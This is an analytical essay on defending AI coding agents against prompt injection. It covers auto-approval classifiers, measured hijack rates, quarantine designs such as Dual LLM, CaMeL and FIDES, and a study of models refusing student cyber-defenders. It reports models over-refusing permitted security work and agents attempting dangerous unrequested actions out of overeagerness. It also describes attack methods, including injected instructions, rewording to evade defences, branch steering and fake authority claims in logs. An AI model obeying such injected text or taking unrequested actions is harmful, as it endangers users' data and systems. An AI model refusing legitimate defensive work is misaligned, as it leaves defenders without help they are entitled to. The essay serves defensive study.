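Claude Code's auto mode replaces human approval with two automatic checks. A probe scans incoming text for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the text. A classifier, itself a language model, then decides whether each potentially harmful command may run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the files the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so text in a suspect package can't reach it directly. To succeed, an attacker has to trick the agent into issuing a command that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

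In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands by the company's employees. Claude had also attempted 52 dangerous actions in real sessions, mostly out of overeagerness, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. This is a particular concern in code review, because a request like "check this package for security holes" doesn't specify which commands the user would accept.

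Codex's Auto-review relies more on a sandbox. Commands run freely inside it, and a separate agent reviews any that need access outside it. In an internal-use example from Trębacz and colleagues, about 7% of 10,000 actions needed review, the reviewer refused seven, and only three led to a question for a person.

Anthropic then compared people with its classifier. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and at one point in each session it replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

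These figures probably understate how careful people are at work, since the testers weren't using their own machines and risked nothing, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anthropic also reports that people stopped only six of the commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would still have run. If that holds outside the study, adding a tired human reviewer to a classifier provides almost no extra protection.

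Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing quite different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

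### No success in 720 attempts

None of this measures resistance to an attacker. For that, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex in the versions available on 17 July. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios with injected instructions, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. Anthropic published these results:

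| Set-up | Hijack rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% (none in 720 attempts) |
| Anthropic's latest models with no approval step | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

As the second row shows, Claude models almost never followed the injected instructions even when nothing would have stopped them, so the classifier had hardly anything to block. The zero in the first row is therefore mostly due to the models, and it doesn't show how often the classifier would protect a user whose agent had been fooled. The Codex rows are more informative about automatic approval, which cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds but did not stop them all. OpenAI had updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so its rate may have changed.

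A test with no successful hijacks should come with an upper bound on the hijack rate, because a low rate can also produce zero successes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If the 720 attempts were independent, one could therefore say with 95% confidence that the true hijack rate on attacks like these is below about 0.4%.

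However, the runs were not independent, because each scenario was repeated ten times, as with LogJack's repeated trials. In the extreme case where all ten runs of a scenario always agree, the test has only 72 independent results, and the upper bound becomes 3/72, or about 4%. Up to roughly one scenario in 25 could then defeat the agent every time, and a sample of 72 might still include none of them. Running each scenario 100 times would lower the bound that assumes independent runs to 0.04%, but only new scenarios can lower the 4% bound.

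The same caution applies to the comparison with Codex. A rate of 5.83% means 42 successful attacks, which could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. With only five, the difference between the two products would be close to the limit of what chance could produce. Anthropic's post gives separate results for text-based and browser tasks but not the number of scenarios in which Codex failed.

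### An attacker who adapts

Even the 4% bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on the newer ones. This is a fair way to test every product on unseen attacks, but a real attacker can buy the current product, practise on it in private and release only the attacks that work. However many attacks from a fixed set fail, the result cannot bound the success rate of an attack selected this way.

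Sonnet 5 ran the planted program in AI Now's Friendly Fire test but withstood all 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' test a few days later. The latest Claude Code version AI Now tested was 2.1.199 (The Hacker News, 2026), while Trajectory Labs used 2.1.205. Anthropic may have changed something between the two versions, but a simpler explanation is that AI Now's attack was unlike anything in Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios.

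In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack built for Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it worked in three of five runs, and that a second version worked in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the rate isn't close to zero for every attack. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an order from the attacker. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs figure for prompt injection, but it does show that an agent with a low hijack rate can still be unsafe to use on hostile files. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware, but the classifier blocked the agent's attempt.

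When Anthropic published the figures, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic approval is better than asking people to click "OK" all day. But he wanted more independent confirmation and pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study.

### A mild warning and a strict policy

If neither people nor classifiers are fully reliable, a developer might add a rule to the agent's standing instructions to make it more careful. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in a related situation. The experiment gave coding agents ordinary debugging work on a small to-do application that depended on a component controlled by someone else. The component's error messages contained injected instructions with ten different aims, such as sending out a password or deleting records. No person or classifier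 approved the agents' commands.

Fu and colleagues compared two written rules. The mild warning told the agent that error messages and other output might contain unsafe instructions and that it should reject harmful requests. The strict policy prohibited whole categories of action, including reading secrets, sending data out, changing permissions and deleting things. To measure how much the rules interfered with legitimate work, they paired each attack with a harmless counterpart that required the same or a closely related action for a legitimate reason.

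| Model and rule | Hijack rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mild warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mild warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, strict policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Without any warning, the hijack rate on the Python version of the application was 98.0% for Sonnet and 84.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. The mild warning barely lowered Sonnet's rate and lowered GPT-5.4-mini's somewhat more. The strict policy stopped most attacks on both models, but GPT-5.4-mini then completed only about one in five harmless tasks. A developer who looked only at the hijack rate would think the policy had worked about equally well for both models.

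The policy failed on harmless work because it judged actions by type. Changing a file's permissions, for example, may be a repair or the start of a break-in, depending on who wanted it and why. Fu and colleagues found one exception, an attack that trapped the agent in endless retries. Legitimate tasks don't retry endlessly, so the policy blocked every such attack on both models without making any harmless task fail.

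The loss in everyday use would probably be smaller, because Fu and colleagues chose harmless tasks that resembled the attacks. Security work constantly involves passwords and permissions, which most programming doesn't, so a defender should expect a larger loss than an ordinary developer. Both models are also older than the current ones, and Fu and colleagues don't expect the exact rates to carry over to larger projects.

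When Fu and colleagues put hostile text in a document that the agent consulted, the hijack rate was 8.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.2% for Sonnet. When the same text came back as a response to something the agent had just done, the rates were 93.3% and 97.8%. This suggests that an agent that only reads a package is much safer than one that also runs it. However, the test covered only three of the ten aims, and Friendly Fire shows that reading isn't always harmless.

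Fu and colleagues also found that attackers can get past defences by rewording their attacks. Codex and Claude Code, running the same two models, mostly or completely blocked three of the original attacks, but the reworded versions succeeded in 33% to 73% of trials. Any defence tested only on the original wording would have looked far stronger than it was.

### Which claims are compatible

AI Now's claim that nobody can cure the flaw in the model is compatible with Trajectory Labs' zero, because the claim is about what an attacker could do in principle and the zero measures how often a particular set of attacks worked. The agents' makers accept the general point. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can be misled and does not guarantee security. Anthropic does not claim in its post to have solved prompt injection, and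 AI Now's evidence does not show that these agents usually run planted programs.

Both sides also agree that people who face many permission prompts approve nearly all of them. The makers conclude that software should decide what to approve, while AI Now concludes that the agent shouldn't have the power to run commands. For most programming the makers have the better case, because developers would realistically otherwise click through the prompts or switch them off. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. But AI Now's advice is sound when an agent reviews code from strangers, because an attacker may have written that code for the agent to read.

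Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This seems to conflict with its own study, but people may do better with fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A person is more likely to think about whether an agent may run a suspect package at all if asked once than if the question appears among a hundred others.

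The underlying disagreement is whether agents belong in cyber defence, and the answer depends largely on what the agent can access. Rehberger and Willison both favour running the agent in a sandbox without passwords or other valuable access. That would limit the harm from an attack like Friendly Fire while still letting the agent review the code. It wouldn't completely satisfy AI Now, because a confined agent can still return a wrong verdict that someone relies on.

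## Designs that separate reading from acting

Rehberger and Willison recommend reviewing strangers' code in a sandbox. The sandbox limits what running code can reach, but text can still influence the agent reading it, so a confined agent can return a false verdict.

A quarantine design prevents the model that reads untrusted material from choosing the system's actions, so an instruction injected into that material can't make the agent delete files or send out a password. But the reading model can still return false information, and the design doesn't contain malware once someone runs it. A team that both reads and runs attack material therefore needs containment as well as quarantine.

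### Sandboxes for malware work

A sandbox for malware should be disposable, like the virtual machines that NIST describes. It should also keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, as Strix did in *AgentTrap*. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises running an agent's code in its own environment with only the network connections it needs.

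Deciding how much network access to give malware in a sandbox is hard. Many malicious programs download their most important part from the attacker's server, so that part can't be observed in a sandbox with no network. But an open connection could alert the attacker or let the program attack other machines. The agent also needs a connection, since its model usually runs on a provider's servers. The team can keep the software that calls the model, along with its API key, outside the sandbox and send only the agent's commands inside.

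Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that queries company databases and runs code to analyse the results. A good sandbox keeps that code away from production systems, but confidential data can still leak through the charts and answers the agent is supposed to produce.

### Willison's two models

Most quarantine designs build on a proposal from April 2023. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, a piece of ordinary software that carries out the privileged model's requests. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

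1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

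An injected instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the user's other emails, because the quarantined model can't delete anything and the privileged model receives only the name VAR1 in place of the email's text.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can show the answer to the privileged model after checking that it is exactly one of the permitted words, because such an answer cannot contain an injected instruction.

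Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user can also still be tricked, since the summary they see could contain a plausible request to copy private data to a website.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic gap in the two-model design and proposes a system called CaMeL to close it. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can't change the plan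 but can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process, which for Bob's document would run as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
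2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their label, as does anything the program derives from it.
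5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow emails only to trusted recipients. If the notes contain an unknown address, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Willison prefers this protection to filters because it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. A filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

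Debenedetti and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved. People have to write and update the rules, and users will tire of a system that often stops to ask them questions, as they do with Claude Code's permission prompts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the system trusts the user's first prompt, so an analyst who pastes part of a suspicious script into it gives that text directly to the privileged model.

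Such systems are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools, and several hundred versions of those tasks with injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences and completed only modestly fewer tasks.

Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of completed tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Hijacking attempts succeeded 16.66% of the time without protection and 0.14% of the time with CaMeL (20 of 13,935). The models completed 59.4% of the harmless tasks without protection and 24.9% with CaMeL. One reason is that the privileged model has to write a working program. With one model, the final program failed to run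 in 68% of sessions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, with no hijacks in 629 attempts and 29 of the 97 harmless tasks completed.

Both papers present rival systems, so their researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Stronger models would probably lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the best ones.

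*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and a filter called PromptArmor on a new set of attacks. The hijack rate was 17.5% without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. The attacks were not adapted to either defence, so the comparison may favour the filter. An attacker can keep trying variations until one gets past a filter, but rewording an instruction doesn't get it past a rule that checks only where a value came from.

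### Labels that follow the data

Researchers at Microsoft developed FIDES, a similar system based on information-flow control, an older branch of computer security that tracks where data comes from and where it may go. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives each piece of data two labels.

The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If *A*, *B* and *C* may read one document and *B*, *C* and *D* may read another, only people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

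{*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}

Two rules use these labels. The agent may take an action with real consequences only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its inputs. It may send information out only if every recipient is on its list of readers. A team can relax the first rule for particular tools, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

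The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name, so the planner can pass it on without reading it. If the planner needs information about the hidden data, it can query a quarantined model whose output is limited to a few possible answers, such as yes or no. FIDES records this limit in the answer's label, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source where it would reject free text.

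Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They did not force the quarantined model to give restricted answers. With the rules off, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent. Hiding the data mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the rules. Averaged over the four sets of tools, FIDES completed 50% of harmless tasks with the rules on, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent, which completed 84% without them.

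In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft has also built prototypes around GitHub's coding agent. One of its examples is an attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public repository to make the agent publish information from a private one. The confidentiality rule suits this case well, because people outside the private repository's list of permitted readers can read a public comment.

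### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six agent designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
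| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | The inputs to those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | Willison's design from 2023 | The values that the quarantined model returns |
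| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | The query that the model wrote before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sorts the files on a computer, a task that resembles malware triage. If the model has a full command line, an attacker can use any file it reads to try to take over the machine. Fixing the commands in advance is safer, but an attacker can still misuse commands for finding and moving files to expose private ones. They prefer to have a separate model read each file and return only a category. A malicious file can then cause its own misfiling but can't affect how other files are handled.

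This works less well for the suspect package, because the same attacker wrote all its files and can put misleading text in each one. Separate readers still help if the system flags the whole package whenever one reader reports something suspicious, because the attacker then has to mislead the reader of every file that contains something incriminating.

The safest design they suggest for coding agents shows the agent a stranger's code only as a formal list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for instance. This suits a developer who wants to use a library, but not an analyst who wants to know whether it is malicious, because the list leaves out the code the analyst needs to inspect.

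### Time and money

These designs are slower and more expensive because they call models more often and repeat failed attempts. *ToolFence* (2026) timed CaMeL on 200 AgentDojo cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times the normal input tokens and 2.73 times the normal output tokens for a typical task. *SPIDES* (2026) and *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) priced two related designs for agents that browse the web. The first design uses information-flow labels, and the second has the agent write and test a whole program before it visits a website.

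| Design and test | Ordinary agent, per task | Protected agent, per task |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on small open-weight models (Xu and colleagues) | 28,000 tokens | 93,700 tokens |
| CaMeL on Qwen3-max (*ToolFence*) | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
| Labels for web agents (*SPIDES*) | $0.17–$0.66 | $0.37–$1.42 |
| Program written in advance for web agents (*Securing Web Agents*) | about $0.35 and 86 seconds | $0.70 and 327 seconds |

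An extra dollar is trivial compared with what an hour of an analyst's time costs, so a team that investigates a few dozen serious cases a day could easily afford any of these. The delay matters more in triage. Processing 20,000 log entries one at a time, at 82 seconds each, would take almost 19 days, although a company could process many at once.

Separating reading from acting doesn't inherently require more tokens. Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent, and no attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. Ordinary software writes CapLite's rules, so they don't depend on a small model's skill. The model commits to its actions before reading anything untrusted, and the software then allows an action only if the user's request contains the exact recipient, amount or other target. CapLite completed 28.1% of the harmless tasks, slightly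 more than CaMeL but less than half as many as the unprotected agent.

Splitting the work between two models may also reduce false refusals for security teams. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and run on the user's own machine, so the provider of the privileged model never sees the private data. A malware analyst could similarly have a local open-weight model read the exploit while a commercial model plans the work, which would keep the attack material away from the commercial model's guardrails. A benchmark of office tasks can't measure how much this would reduce false refusals.

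### Sorting samples into fixed categories

Triage seems well suited to a quarantined reader. The model reads a sample and returns "harmful", "harmless" or "needs more work". The software rejects any other output, so an injected instruction can't reach the agent's tools.

However, the attacker may not need the tools. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no from an untrusted source is unlikely to cause a prompt injection because it contains so little information, but in triage the attacker may only want to change that answer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for sorting security alerts in which a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps without further human review.

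The perfect scores on AgentDojo don't cover this danger. Xu and colleagues calculated hijack rates without the 20 test cases in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the agent's final answer, and they say that CapLite doesn't defend against those attacks. Costa and colleagues also discounted attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Both decisions are reasonable for an assistant that sends emails and makes payments, but an attack that produces a false malware verdict is of this kind.

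Pandey and Bhujang's experiment with GPT-4o mini provides some direct evidence that restricting a model's answers isn't enough. When text in the logs falsely claimed to come from the security team, the model classified 68% of malicious entries as harmless. Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%, but when they also restricted the model to a fixed set of answers, the rate was 33%. With 120 malicious entries per test, that increase is probably not due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim. It controls the form of the answer, and the attacker's preferred answer is one of the permitted ones.

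Choi and colleagues recommend separating the attacker's text from facts that ordinary software has verified, such as a file's structure. They also told the model to distrust any text in a file that describes what the file does, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still judged 42.9% of their malicious samples harmless. They conclude that the defence has to depend more on the verified facts than on telling the model to distrust the text.

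The alert-sorting system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating one. It can close an alert only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless or shows that the alert contains no sign of an attack. Failing to find other suspicious events isn't enough. The rule is sensible, but it is part of a prompt, so a model misled by a false explanation may treat the standard as met.

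A team could enforce the rule in software by letting the quarantined reader raise a sample's priority but never close a case. Clearing the sample would then require verified facts or a person's decision. A misleading comment could at most keep a file from moving up the queue. However, the reader would no longer save people the work of clearing harmless files, which is a large part of why teams want AI triage.

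### Investigations that depend on what the agent finds

An incident responder might find a log entry showing that a scheduled job downloaded a file. The responder looks for that file on other machines, finds a new user account on one of them, and checks where that account has logged in. Each step depends on the result of the last, and an attacker may have written any of those results.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions and a single final answer would work whatever the data contained. Otherwise it is data-dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the data to choose its next step. Their results with GPT-4o suggest how much this matters:

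| AgentDojo tools | Data-dependent tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent, no rules | Completed by FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |

The protected agent lost about 46 percentage points in the Slack and banking sets, which had many data-dependent tasks, compared with 16 points in the office set. The sets also differed in other ways, and GPT-4o's mistakes caused part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were intentional, because the task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The same rule would block an agent that tries to follow the advice in a capture-the-flag write-up.

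CaMeL can handle some tasks in which later steps depend on data found earlier. In the responder's case, its program could extract the file's name and search every machine for it without passing the name to the planner. The program can also branch on different findings, but the planner has to write each branch in advance.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far this kind of planning can go. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where the next step nearly always depends on what appears. The average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. Of the tasks it could solve without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28% on a single attempt and 57% with five attempts per task.

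This is better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks often depend less on live data than they seem to, because routines such as dismissing a pop-up recur across tasks and developers can prepare them once. Malware analysis also has such routines, including listing a package's files, extracting strings and checking signatures. Planning in advance is probably much less useful for a new kind of malware, where the important step is unexpected.

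An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content on a web page could make the reading model give a false answer, which sent the program down a branch that the planner had written for another situation. They call this branch steering. The attacker can't add an action to the plan, but can influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Neither of the two cross-checks the researchers tried stopped it reliably. In an investigation, branch steering might lead the agent to a planned step that closes the case as not suspicious.

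FIDES can plan as it goes, but in the same study a version based on it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. It used so many because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. *Twin Agent* (2026) presents another compromise for agents that repair software. An exploring agent reads the untrusted bug report and passes short hints to a second agent, which carries out the repair. Hints make the second agent more flexible than a yes or no would, but they also give an attacker more room to influence it.

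The rules are especially awkward when a responder wants to act on a finding. To block an attacker's server, the agent needs an address that appears only in the untrusted logs. CapLite would stop and ask the user to confirm the address, which is probably right when the block could cut off a customer.

Malware analysts have more freedom because most of their steps affect only a disposable machine. They can let one agent read and experiment freely inside the sandbox, then quarantine its report. The agent outside would receive answers in a fixed format and pass any free text to a person without reading it. The report could still be false, but it couldn't trigger an action on the company's real systems.

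Text passed between the two agents needs careful handling, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator got text from a database agent and included it in a request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction injected into the database made it send private data to an outsider, even though CaMeL was working correctly in each agent. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, the hijack rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. SentinelOne's malware system, in which several agents check one another's findings, passes text between agents in a similar way.

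## How often defenders are refused: the cyber defence competition study

Quarantine designs limit what hostile text can make an agent do, but they don't help a defender whose model refuses to work on the text. The most direct evidence on how often that happens comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that student defenders made to language models during a competition, and found that the models had refused 12.2% of them.

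### The requests and the count

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams in the United States defend live systems while professional hackers attack them. Each of the 2,390 exchanges consists of one request and one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The students had permission to do everything the competition required, so Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as false.

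Software searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse, and counted the answer as a refusal if it found even one. It used other text patterns to sort the requests by task and to search them for eleven attack words, including "exploit" and "payload", and for claims of authorisation, such as a mention of the "blue team" (the defending side).

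| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

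The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening is odd, because hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into, which sounds less like an attack than taking malware apart does. The paper's text doesn't give the number of requests per task, so the rate could come from 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

### Attack words and what they explain

Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained it, a difference far too large to be chance. But only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have included any of the eleven words, given the two refusal rates and the overall rate of 12.2%. Those requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, and the other 255 or so were of requests with none of the words.

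The paper describes the two groups of requests as semantically equivalent, but the students wrote them for different purposes. A student who types "exploit" is often asking for something closer to an attack than one who doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of what the student is asking for.

In a second, more informative analysis, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a request whether the model would refuse it. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5. A classifier based only on attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. *AI Safety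 as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post about the study, attributes the refusals mostly to surface vocabulary, which fits this result less well. If the overall meaning matters more, a defender can't avoid refusals just by leaving out a few words.

### Why saying "I'm authorised" may not help

The models refused requests that included a claim of authorisation almost twice as often as other requests. They refused 50.0% of requests that contained both such a claim and an attack word, the highest rate in the study. That figure probably represents five refusals in ten requests, because the published percentages are consistent with one another only if there were about ten such requests.

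Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. A claim of authorisation may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive. Or the model may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them in jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its guardrails). A simpler possibility is that students mentioned their authorisation mainly when they knew the request looked bad.

The rephrasing test was meant to settle this. A language model removed the claim from requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the tasks stayed the same, but it is still weak. Only about 100 to 150 requests contained a claim, so the fall amounts to around ten requests.

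Campbell and colleagues also describe rewriting *refused* requests. If they re-ran only those, the number of refusals could only fall or stay the same. Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat even with the original wording. The paper doesn't report re-running the refused requests unchanged as a control. In the one example it prints, a student wanted a program to try default passwords across a network for a competition try-out. The rewritten version still mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge", and Llama answered it.

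The effect may still be real. In the *Poisoned Identifiers* experiments, too, Opus 4.6 refused a harmless task only when the request described it as security work. This matters for agents because developers often state in an agent's standing instructions that it is authorised to analyse threats. Campbell and colleagues fear that such statements will increase refusals, though they did not test agents.

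A model may be right to ignore a typed claim of authorisation, since an attacker can type the same words. Campbell wants the surrounding system to signal to the model that a user is authorised, rather than leaving this to text in the prompt. That requires someone to check who the user is.

### How far to trust the numbers

Three of the researchers read 200 of the answers to check the software. They agreed well with one another, and the software agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time. The software marked 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers found 35%, so Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

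That conclusion doesn't follow. The figures imply that the software wrongly marked 35 of the 100 answers it counted as refusals, and missed 5 refusals among the 100 answers it passed. In the full data, it passed about seven times as many answers as it marked. If both error rates held there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out, and the corrected total would still be about 12%.

The overall refusal rate may therefore be about right by luck, but the rates for individual tasks are less reliable. The software's misuse patterns include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful description of a malware sample might well contain either phrase, so some of the malware analysis responses counted as refusals were probably good answers.

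It is also unclear whether the 12.2% counts only outright refusals. According to the paper, it also includes polite deflections and answers too vague to use. Campbell's post describes it as outright refusals only, and adds that counting vague answers would raise it. Most of the printed patterns would catch an open refusal but miss a vague answer.

Campbell also reports that the models were somewhat more likely to help when a student described damage already under way, but not if the request also included attack words or a claim of authorisation. The post gives no figures for this. The paper doesn't show that refusals made any team lose the competition. Its methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its score, but its results don't report that comparison.

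### The zero for log analysis

Later reports are less reassuring than the 0% refusal rate for log analysis, which is most security agents' main task. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to a weaker model. The following month, commercial models blocked logs that Hugging Face's responders needed.

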